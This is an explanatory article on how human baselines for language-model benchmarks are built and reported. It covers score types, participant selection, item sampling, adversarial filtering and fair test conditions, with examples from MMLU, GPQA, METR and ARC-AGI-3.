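# Human baselines for language-model benchmarks: measuring how people perform, what it costs and how to compare the result with a model

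## What a human baseline is and what it is for

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a benchmark's questions under stated conditions. Researchers who build benchmarks for language models often publish a human baseline beside the models' scores. Without one, a reader who learns that a model scored 72% cannot tell whether the benchmark was hard.

A benchmark is, roughly, a set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly stricter definition, which also requires that a community of researchers has adopted the data and the metric as a shared way of comparing methods. Each question or task is an item, and the answer that the benchmark's developers count as correct is the reference answer. An attempt is one try at one item by one person or model. The success rate is the share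 of attempts that end in a correct final answer, however the person or model reached it.

The invented benchmark below has five items. Ruth, Tomas and Ines have taken it, and a cross marks each wrong answer.

| Item | Reference answer | Ruth | Tomas | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many minutes pass between 22:40 and 01:15? | 155 | 155 | 155 | 215 ✗ |
| 2. What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney ✗ | Canberra |
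| 3. How many times does the letter r occur in "refrigerator"? | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 ✗ |
| 4. A notebook and a pen cost $1.10 together. The notebook costs $1 more than the pen. What does the pen cost? | 5 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents ✗ | 10 cents ✗ |
| 5. Averaged over time, which planet is nearest to Earth? | Mercury | Venus ✗ | Venus ✗ | Mercury |

Ruth got four items right, Tomas two and Ines two. That makes eight correct answers in fifteen attempts, a success rate of 53%.

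### Participants, raters and validators

A human baseline comes only from participants, the people who answer a benchmark's items. People also work on benchmarks as raters, who judge answers or explanations written by people or models, and as validators, who check that each question has a right answer and that the reference answer is correct.

On the invented test, a rater would have to decide whether "$0.05" counts as "5 cents". A validator would check item 5 closely. Without the words "averaged over time", the question has two defensible answers, because Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet does, but Mercury is closer on average.

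Real benchmarks contain many invalid questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that put the rate at 2% for the mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and at 42% for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The rate across all of GSM8K is probably lower than 42%, because the chart behind that figure plots "precision" among fifty items, which normally means the share of the fifty most suspicious items that turned out to be invalid.

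Papers often use one name for several of these jobs, and "annotator" causes the most confusion. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and models work out whether "they" means one person or several, the annotators are the participants who answered the items. The annotators in *KnowMe-Bench* (2026) were also participants. Three people with master's-level training wrote answers to questions about a long narrative, and a language model then rated their answers and the models' answers with the source of each answer hidden.

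In the text-generation papers that *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) surveys, "human evaluation" means people rating generated text, though the term sounds like a test of humans. The clearest label for the people being tested is "human baseline subjects", from *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting how scientific experiments turn out. These subjects were experts whom the researchers recruited separately from the experts who built the benchmark.

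GPQA is a benchmark of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers used the answers of human "validators" both to measure human performance and to select questions for a subset. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores as 65% for experts, who held or were working towards a PhD in the field, and 34% for highly skilled outsiders, who had the web and spent over half an hour on average. The subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions and has become a standard test for leading models. A question was included only if both experts answered it correctly and most of the outsiders did not, so a human score on Diamond computed from those same answers partly reflects the selection rule.

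### Four scores from fifteen answers

Suppose the makers of the five-item test want to report a single human score. The average of the three people is 53%, and the best individual score is Ruth's 80%. A majority-vote score treats the most common answer to each item as the group's answer. That score is 60%, because the group gets items 1 to 3 right but misses the pen and planet items, where two people made the same mistake. A panel score is the share of items that at least a set number of people solved, whoever they are. It is 100% if one solver is enough and zero if all three must be right.

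So the makers of this test could honestly report a human score of 53%, 60%, 80% or 100%, as long as they said which one it was. Makers don't always say, and the type of score can change within one benchmark. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced the human figures in SuperGLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. Its leaderboard lists two different types of score in the same row. The 80% for judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences is an average of people's separate scores, while the 93.6% for judging whether one sentence follows from another comes from a majority vote among five people per item.

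The scoring of models has a close relative of the one-solver panel score. Pass@k counts an item as solved if any of k attempts is correct. It comes from tests of programming, where a model can write several candidate programs and automatic checks pick out the ones that work; *PythonSaga* (2024) traces it to a paper from 2019. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. The usual remedy, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits to the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, is to collect a larger number of attempts n, count the correct ones c, and compute for each item

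$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. The benchmark's score is the mean over its items.

The formula also works on people if we treat Ruth, Tomas and Ines as three attempts. With k = 1, it gives their average score, 53%. With k = 2, every pair includes someone who solved item 1, and the same is true of items 2 and 3. Items 4 and 5 each have only one solver, whom a random pair misses a third of the time, so the score is (3 + 2 × ⅔) / 5, or 87%. With k = 3, it reaches 100%. The score rises even though nobody got better at the test, so a panel score means little unless the panel's size is reported with it.

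The analogy is imperfect because the formula assumes independent attempts from a single source. Three people are three sources, and they may share a misconception, as Ruth and Tomas do about Venus.

Models' scores also depend on how many attempts count. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave models three attempts at each of 340 hard mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 30.4% per attempt, but solved 44.1% of the problems at least once in three attempts (pass@3). A benchmark can also require success on every attempt, as *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does with elementary questions. The top five models solved 96% to 98% of items on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every repeat of all four related questions in a family correctly.

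A fair comparison uses equivalent measures, such as a model's score on one attempt and the average person's score, or the model's pass@3 score and the score of a panel of three people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers to justify using a human figure that is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model.

### Which number for which use

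Benchmark makers use human baselines to show that the items can be solved, to provide a scale for interpreting a model's score, and to support claims such as "human level". These purposes require different measures of human performance.

One solver, no matter who, is enough to show that an item can be solved, so the right figure is the panel score with a threshold of one. All five invented items pass. Son and colleagues gave 79 problems to five teams of five, whose members included medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and researchers with doctorates. At least one team solved each of 40 problems (50.6%), which shows that those 40 can be solved. The other 39 might be sound but very hard, too long for a session of four and a half hours, or flawed, and we can't tell which from the human result.

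Multiple-choice tests need more care because people can guess the right answer by luck. If three people guess at random on a four-option question, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will be right. This is one reason to report the random-guessing score alongside the human score. Reuel and colleagues include both among their criteria for a good benchmark.

A baseline used to give a score a scale should represent a typical member of some group that the reader can picture. Stanford HAI puts very different benchmarks on one chart by expressing the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than the human figure. That percentage depends on which human baseline is used. A model that gets four of the five invented items right scores 150% of the baseline if the baseline is the average person, 133% if it is the majority vote, 100% if it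 is Ruth and 80% if it is the panel. Readers who want to compare the model with an ordinary person need the 150% figure, and would be badly misled if they were given the 80% instead.

A claim that a model performs at "human level" or "expert level" needs a score from the people it refers to. A model that scored 50% on GPQA would beat the skilled outsiders and lose to the specialists, so whether it is "better than humans" depends on the group. On *Quantum-Audit* (2026), a test of knowledge about quantum computing, participants averaged 57.2% overall, and the experts among them averaged 74.6%. Most of the models it charts score above 57.2%, but only some score above 74.6%.

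"Expert" can mean a member of a profession or someone who ranks highly. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark built on detective cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed at "expert" level, which there means the top 5% of the people tested, whether or not they are detectives. The two definitions can produce quite different baselines. In the Soohak sessions, the team of researchers scored below the best undergraduate teams, so a baseline from professional mathematicians would have been lower than one from the top scorers. Son and colleagues attribute this to a format that rewards contest training and quick solutions.

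For claims about people in general, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system. A system above the median on an ability matches at least half of that sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost everyone in it. The paper mentions the sample's best score as a somewhat stronger bar, but notes that its uncertainty is hard to quantify. The best score also depends on the sample size, because adding people can raise it but never lower it.

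"Superhuman" ought to mean better than the best people. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that chess and quiz-show programs were called superhuman after they beat Garry Kasparov and the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. In language research, the word has often meant better than a handful of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

### Where models stand in late 2026

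*SuperGLUE* (2019) chose tasks because people did much better on them than machines, and the models it tested scored nearly 20 points below people. A five-point error in the human score would not have changed any conclusion.

People no longer have a clear lead over models on several well-known benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI, leading models now meet or exceed the established human baselines on SuperGLUE and MMLU, and have reached or approached the one for GPQA Diamond. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because scores have bunched at the top; the best was 95.45% in September 2026. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which ordinary people used to outscore models, no longer has the words "Still Surpasses" in its headline about human reasoning.

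When models score at or above the human baseline, the conclusion that they match or outperform people depends on where that baseline was set. Some baselines are based on very little data. According to the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 98% human score for the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 came from one person. ARC Prize now lists several models at 98.5% on that test.

Better-documented figures can also be disputed. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* tests whether the best model beats "mean human accuracy", which first required deciding which humans to use. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, crowdworkers who did not scored 69.0%, and local students with training in the subject scored 80.8%. A model at 75% would beat both groups of crowdworkers but not the students. The researchers wanted to know whether models could stand in for student assistants,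 and they judged the crowdworkers unlikely to be a suitable control group for that purpose.

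## Choosing the people and the questions

Anyone making a human baseline has to choose who will take the test and, since few people will answer thousands of items, which items to give them. The claim the baseline has to support should determine who they choose.

| Participants | A claim their score can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | The model beats people who do small online tasks for pay | Skill and effort vary with pay and screening |
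| A representative sample of adults | The model beats a stated share of the adult population | Most people can only guess at specialist items |
| Students | The model does as well as someone with training in the subject | One university's students may be unusual |
| Professionals | The model does as well as people who do such work for a living | A profession is often much broader than the item |
| Specialists in the item's own field | The model does as well as people who know this subject well | They are scarce and expensive |
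| The benchmark's authors | The items can be solved | They already know the answers |

People with the same label can differ a good deal, because benchmark makers usually screen them before testing. Tedeschi and colleagues report that for six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, crowdworkers first did a practice round, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real items. The baseline for those tasks therefore describes the better half of the crowdworkers, after practice. For ReCoRD, a reading task in the same collection, the makers hired 2,257 workers at about $3.60 an hour and required only that they be in one of three countries and have a good record on at least 50 earlier assignments. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that the low pay partly explains why models beat people on ReCoRD.

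Screening can also match participants to the population a claim is about. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions in which following a rule may conflict with achieving a goal, admitted only crowdworkers aged 23 or older with work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. Seven of them judged each of the 1,200 scenarios. Their answers are a reasonable guide to how working adults would decide, but a poorer guide to how adults in general would.

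### MMLU's two human figures

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) published it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* with two human figures, 34.5% and about 89.8%. The lower figure comes from people without special training who answered questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. They did only a little better than random guessing, which scores 25%.

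Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the higher figure without having anyone take the test. For the real exams behind MMLU's questions, they looked for the 95th-percentile score, meaning the score of someone who did better than 95% of the people who sat that exam. For the US Medical Licensing Examinations, which correspond to MMLU's "Professional Medicine" task, that score is around 87%. Where they had no such figure, they made an "educated guess".

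So 89.8% is an estimate that doesn't describe any actual person. Matching it would take one person in the top 5% in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects, or a committee with a strong candidate for each. The exam scores behind it also come from different questions than MMLU's, which students collected from practice material and other free sources online.

The choice between the two figures once made a large difference. In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, well above the crowdworkers but less than half the expert estimate. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the o1 model, two versions of which scored 90.8% and 92.3%. Those scores are one to two and a half points above the expert estimate, a margin too small to mean much because the estimate contains guesses. The questions also contain errors. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*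 (2026), which introduces a newer knowledge benchmark, cites an analysis that put MMLU's error rate at 6.5% overall and above 50% in several subjects.

### GPQA's experts and outsiders

GPQA measured both experts and non-experts. Experts wrote the questions, then two other experts in the same field and three skilled people from outside it tried to answer each one. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* reports that pay was about $95 an hour. The non-experts could use the web, were offered large bonuses for correct answers, and spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

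The outsiders scored 34%, only nine points above chance and 31 points below the experts' 65%. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, since the outsiders were capable, well paid and in no hurry. That gap is better evidence about the value of training in a field than MMLU's 55-point gap, which comes from comparing crowdworkers' answers with an estimate of how other people would score.

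In GPQA, 65% of the experts' answers matched the question writer's. When the answers differed, either the expert or the question could be at fault. GPQA found from the experts' comments that in about a quarter of these cases the expert had acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the score to 74%. The 65% measures the experts' performance, while the 74% is closer to an estimate of how many questions have an answer that experts accept.

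Both scores are for the full, unfiltered set of questions, but people often attribute them to the wrong set. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list of the tests the company runs on AI models, gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on GPQA Diamond. Those can't be the Diamond scores, because Diamond's selection rule allowed at most one demonstrable mistake by an expert per question, so the same experts would score close to 100% on it.

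A useful human score for Diamond has to come from new experts. In 2024 OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The drop from nearly 100% shows how much selection would inflate the first experts' score. Some of them will have guessed correctly or happened to know the exact subtopic, which new experts are less likely to do on the same questions.

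OpenAI's o1 averaged 77.3% with one attempt per question, scoring about 93% in physics and 65% in chemistry. OpenAI wrote that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. A later OpenAI post, *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), gives GPQA an "expert baseline of 70%", presumably from the same experts. Published expert scores on "GPQA" therefore include 65%, 70% and 74%, all with a sound basis.

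### Skilled people without context

Two people with equal general ability can perform very differently on a task if one of them already knows the material around it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this with its own software. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took five recent issues (bug reports or change requests) from an internal METR code repository and split one of them in two. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve the issues, and asked outside contractors to attempt them as well.

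On the four tasks for which both times exist, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Maintainers needed 5 minutes for each of three tasks and 20 minutes for the fourth, while contractors needed between 69 and 113 minutes. One of the five-minute tasks, writing simple comments across ten files, took a contractor 93 minutes. On the 20-minute task, the contractor's work still needed changes before METR could use it, so the ratio for that task understates the difference.

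METR draws its contractors for human baselines from a pool of professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. But the contractors lacked context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, a maintainer remembers earlier bugs, knows where things are in the code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

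Some of the knowledge the contractors lacked was about tools and methods. They had to look up DVC, a program for managing data and experiments, or remind themselves how bootstrapping, a statistical technique, works. Even a very good engineer may never have needed either. A maintainer who moved to an unfamiliar repository would presumably lose most of the advantage, although METR didn't test that. Four tasks at one organisation are also far too few to give a general multiplier.

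The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a model's measured ability may correspond to that of a person with little context. Contractors' times are therefore a suitable baseline for testing whether a model can do what a competent newcomer can. A company that wants to know whether a model could replace its own maintainers needs the maintainers' times, which are much harder to beat.

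Skill affects speed separately from context. METR noted in a January 2026 post that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. Its figures may therefore overstate how long the best engineers would take, even on tasks where nobody has inside knowledge.

Researchers can also give participants some context before the test. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures skill in choosing and interpreting AI experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. It paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the task's field and writing a short review before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the baseline. This sets the baseline well above what a typical researcher would manage without preparation.

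### A cross-section of adults or specialists

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want a baseline for general intelligence, so they propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare AI systems with the sample on each. They want a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability. They limit it to adults with a secondary education because the real-world situations of interest require knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and that formal education sharpens.

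A sample like this has advantages over the usual sample of crowdworkers. Its definition doesn't depend on who happened to be online that week, so another team can draw a comparable sample and check the result. It also yields a spread of scores, so researchers can say a model scores better than 80% of adults instead of comparing it with one average. It can also reveal tasks that almost everyone finds easy but an AI system does poorly, which a test made only for specialists would miss.

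But a cross-section of adults works badly for specialist questions. MMLU's crowdworkers and GPQA's outsiders both scored within ten points of chance, and a cross-section would be unlikely to do better on GPQA. When nearly everyone is guessing, the scores give almost no indication of how hard the questions are for someone who knows the subject. Enlarging the sample hardly helps. If one adult in 10,000 works in a particular subfield, a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 10% chance of including anyone from it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human ability.

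The case for recruiting specialists is strongest when somebody will act on the comparison. A laboratory deciding whether to rely on a model's predictions about chemistry experiments wants to know how well chemists predict the results. For assessments of dangerous capabilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that developers may overstate a model's risk if the human sample performs below its real ability. Recruiting the wrong people can have the same effect.

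Researchers who recruit specialists still have to decide how closely to match them to the questions. *SciPredict* assigned its human subjects to questions in their own areas, so that a biologist's ignorance of physics would not lower the expert score. Nearly three quarters of them held doctorates, though 7.7% had only a bachelor's degree. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, gave its participants questions from all seven of its disciplines, on the grounds that a well-rounded scholar should have broad foundations. Its score shows what one broadly educated scholar knows. The *SciPredict* score is closer to what a department could achieve by passing each question to the right colleague, so a model that scores higher than a single scholar might still score lower than a department.

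A representative sample is the better choice for questions about memory, attention or everyday reasoning. It is close to useless for questions that require years of training, and the baseline for those should come from specialists. GPQA tested both specialists and non-specialists, which is worth doing where the budget allows because the gap between their scores shows how much of the difficulty comes from specialist knowledge.

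### Participants who already know the items

People who wrote the items should not take the test, because a correct answer to their own question shows only that they remember what they decided. Reviewers are a less obvious problem. They may also remember the answers, and they have often shaped the wording until it made sense to them or persuaded the authors to drop questions they got wrong. A baseline from reviewers will usually be too high, which makes models look worse by comparison.

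The remedy is to recruit separate people for the baseline, as *SciPredict* did. *GAIN* also used crowdworkers who were not among the three annotators who had checked its quality. Where specialists are scarce, a team can instead have each expert answer only questions they have not seen before. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this for its expert baseline and gave the experts 15 to 30 minutes per question.

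Authors and colleagues can still show that a task is possible. METR confirmed that a person could complete each of its tasks, often by having its own staff try them, but left those attempts out of its human baseline figures.

### Drawing a subset of the items

Testing people on every item is often too expensive, so most teams use a subset. In a simple random sample, every item is equally likely to be selected, so the subset should differ from the whole benchmark only by chance. These differences tend to be larger in a small subset, which may miss a rare kind of item.

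Stratified sampling prevents that. The team divides the items into groups, for example by subject or difficulty, and draws a set number at random from each. *IslamicTurathBench* used a stratified subset of 148 questions covering all seven disciplines, three difficulty levels and three formats.

*EgoIntent* (2026), a video benchmark about what people are doing and what they will do next, documents its selection of questions unusually well. The team drew 320 of the benchmark's 3,014 short steps, 21 from each of 15 scenes and one extra from five of them. They used a fixed random seed so that anyone can repeat the draw, and froze the list before collecting any human answers. A team that had already seen the answers could, even unintentionally, choose items that favour people or models.

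The makers of *EgoIntent* also warn readers not to treat the subset as an ordinary random sample, because equal quotas give rare scenes more weight than they have in the full benchmark. To estimate a score for the whole benchmark, a team has to weight each group by its true share:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of the benchmark's items in group $h$, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the score on the items drawn from that group.

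Suppose a benchmark has 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, and a team tests people on 50 of each. To rule out luck, assume that each set of 50 represents its group perfectly.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Subset of 50 + 50 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 86% |
| Model | 90% | 60% | 75% | 84% |

If the team compares the people's score on the subset with the model's score on the whole benchmark, it will mistakenly conclude that the model leads by 11.5 points. On the same 100 items, the model leads by 2.5 points. After weighting, the people lead by 2 points. The last two comparisons are both fair, and they differ because they weight hard items differently.

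Tedeschi and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in almost all of SuperGLUE's tasks. Models took the full test sets, while people answered 300 of 1,400 items on word meanings, 500 of 3,000 on whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 on most other tasks. For one set of yes-or-no questions, those 100 items were about 3% of the test. The samples were random, so they don't systematically favour either side, but 100 items can easily be a few points easier or harder than the rest. Scoring the models on the same 100 would have removed much of that luck, because an easy sample raises both scores. This would take almost no extra work, since the models' answers to those items already exist.

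A team with enough participants can cover more of the benchmark by dividing the items among them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* split its items into four blocks of 48, with some items common to all blocks, and gave each person one block. The models also answered 28 items that required looking up the surrounding discussion, and the study excludes these from its comparison with people.

The best of the 73 participants scored 95.7%, just above the best model's 94.5%, but answered only one block of items. The highest of 73 scores on short tests will usually include some good luck, so this score is weak evidence that the participant would beat the model on all the items.

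### Items selected because models fail them

Many benchmark makers remove items that current models can solve, a practice known as adversarial filtering. This keeps a test difficult for longer but distorts the comparison between models and people.

Suppose a model and a person each answer 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If the benchmark's maker then deletes the 700 items that the model solved, the model scores zero on the remaining 300, while the person scores about 70%. Real mistakes overlap because some items are hard for everyone, so the person's score would also fall, but rarely as far as the model's.

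Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering a dataset affects model performance. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which takes one model as the "adversary". It trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the items, removes the items that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. They applied it to four language datasets with 18 adversaries.

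Filtering with stronger adversaries generally left harder items. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, and scores fell most for models built on the same base as the adversary. A low score on a filtered test may therefore depend more on which model did the filtering than on what models in general can do.

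Filtering can lower people's scores too. Phang and colleagues found that AFLite kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of those items probably have no single right answer, so even a careful person will lose marks on them. Both scores are then too low, the model's because of the selection and the person's because of the ambiguity, and there is no general way to tell which effect is larger.

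Kwa and colleagues name HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as benchmarks whose makers filtered problems against the best models of the time. While making FrontierScience, a set of science problems, OpenAI discarded some tasks that its internal models had solved, and it expects the test to be somewhat biased against those models relative to others. Selection bias could also arise without a formal filter. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within a year or two, and that this could introduce some selection bias.

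Selecting questions by how well people did on them creates the opposite bias. For its shortest tasks, which take seconds, METR began with a set of 71 and dropped those that more than one human participant had failed, leaving 66. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on these tasks (95%), and the filter probably raised that rate.

A benchmark maker who needs to filter items can limit the resulting bias by first setting aside a random sample of the original items and testing both people and models on it. The filter doesn't affect the gap between people and models on that sample. If people lead by 30 points on the filtered test and by 5 on the random sample, most of the 30-point lead came from the choice of items.

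## Giving people and models the same test

If people do a practice round and the model does not, or the model can run code while people work in their heads, some of the gap between their scores comes from the test conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose giving human participants the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. The number of attempts, feedback, time limits and the form in which people see the item can matter just as much.

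| Condition | A mismatch that would distort the comparison |
|---|---|
| Instructions | People read a page explaining the task, while the model gets only the question |
| Worked examples and practice | People do a practice round, while the model sees no solved items |
| Attempts | The model gets three tries at each item and people get one |
| Feedback | People see the right answer after each item, and the model doesn't |
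| Tools and web access | The model can search the web and people can't |
| Time limit | People have ten minutes per item, while the model can work for as long as it needs |
| Answer format | People choose from four options, while the model has to write its own answer |
| Text or image | People see a picture, while the model gets a grid of numbers |

Some mismatches are easy to fix. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), people took four-question quizzes and saw the answer after each question. To give the models similar help, the researchers kept the earlier answers in the prompt.

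Which tools to allow depends on what the test is meant to measure. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a model can look up historical events online, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. *AwarenessBench* (2026) let participants use pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but banned search engines and chatbots. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so their scores can't serve as a baseline for people working without AI.

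The choice between text and images is harder to settle. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people played a graphical version of a game and models played a text version with the same instructions. Burnell and colleagues regard text input as an easier form of reading in one sense, because the model doesn't have to pick out letters and words from an image. For puzzles about shapes, text may be harder than images, and models' results on one set of these puzzles, ConceptARC, depend heavily on which of the two they get.

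Developers should report any differences between the human test and the model's test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires this, along with a description of the human test's conditions, including the resources people could use.

### The human tests for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games, which its makers call environments. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells and has several levels. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by trying things.

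The ARC Prize Foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and models received the same prompt and the same list of available actions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) prints the full prompt, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Each person had one attempt at each game but could restart the level they were on.

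The staff never mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing to the participants, and the models' prompt doesn't name the benchmark either. A person who knew the name could have practised on the public games. Withholding the name is less effective with models, which may recognise a test anyway. When the foundation ran Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the previous benchmark in the series, the model's reasoning used ARC's number codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC.

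People played about nine games in a session, so most of their attempts came after some practice with this kind of game. The foundation writes that neither side had an informational advantage, but that is true only of what people and models were told. People had to stop after 30 minutes, while the foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The foundation argues that this cap hardly affects models' scores, because the scoring gives very little credit for such inefficient play.

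The foundation has published 342 step-by-step replays of people playing the 25 public games, so other researchers can check its figures and study where players got stuck. At least two people completed each game, but only 145 of the 342 plays (42%) succeeded. All ten players succeeded on one game, while only two of 14 did on another. The foundation gives the total number of participants as 458 in its post about the dataset and 486 in the paper.

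### Failing an item one could solve

A failed attempt doesn't prove that the person lacked the ability. On the invented test, Ines and Tomas each lost a mark, but for different reasons. Ines counted three r's in "refrigerator". She can count to four, and would probably find the missing letter if someone asked her to check. Tomas thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, so he would have to learn the correct answer before he could give it.

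Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying knowledge or ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet in experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, but their poor control of their hands keeps them from showing it.

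Slips like Ines's are common even among people who are doing well. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In 144 completed games, they found 136 inputs that differed from what the participant meant to do, such as a click just outside a button, or about one slip per thousand actions. They found seven slips in 119 successful runs by models.

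People corrected all but two of their slips, usually because they could see that something had gone wrong. People can rarely see this on a multiple-choice test, so a slip there tends to make the whole item wrong. Liu and colleagues analysed only completed games, so their count excludes any slip that ruined a game.

Giving up probably explains more of the failures on ARC-AGI-3 than the time limit does. In the foundation's tests, staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones. In at least half of the failed attempts, therefore, players stopped with most of their time left, and some might have succeeded if they had kept going.

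The pay gave participants little reason to persist with hard games. They received $115 to $140 for the session and $5 for each game they completed, so abandoning a hard game cost them at most $5 and left more time for easier ones. A few rushed through the games with little effort, and the foundation excluded their sessions because it thought they had misread the incentives, though they may have understood them correctly. Excluding such people is defensible, but it raises the success rate, so a team should write down its exclusion rule before testing and report the scores with and without the excluded sessions.

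Liu and colleagues used different incentives. They gave participants up to 60 minutes for each game, paid them extra for extra time, and barred anyone who gave up on a game from playing the remaining ones. Before the real games began, participants also had to complete a practice game within ten minutes. This kind of requirement screens out people who misunderstood the instructions or the controls, but also some who understood them and weren't good enough at the game.

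Fatigue is a risk in long tests. *AwarenessBench* could take participants up to five hours, and its instructions recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes. A team can check for fatigue by giving each person the items in a different random order. If people do worse on an item when it comes late in the session, tiredness or boredom has lowered the score.

A baseline meant to measure how reliably people do a job should include slips and lapses, since people make them at work too. To find out whether people can solve an item at all, a team should instead give them plenty of time, a reason to persist and a chance to check their answers.

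Mistakes by people and models should be judged by the same standard. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that researchers often ask whether a model's good score hides a lack of competence, but seldom whether a bad score hides competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. A team does this if it excuses people's mistakes as carelessness but treats every mistake by a model as proof that the model can't do the task.

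### A grammar test with and without examples

A dispute about nested sentences shows how much a few examples can change a comparison. The sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") inside another pair ("keys" and "are"). To get both verbs right, a reader or a model has to track which noun goes with each verb.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The researchers checked whether each model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models were almost perfect when the inner noun and verb were side by side, as in "the man holds". When the researchers added three words such as "near the cabinets", the models fell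 below 50% on the inner verb in one condition, where a singular noun stood between two plural ones. In an earlier experiment in Italian, people had scored above chance on similar sentences.

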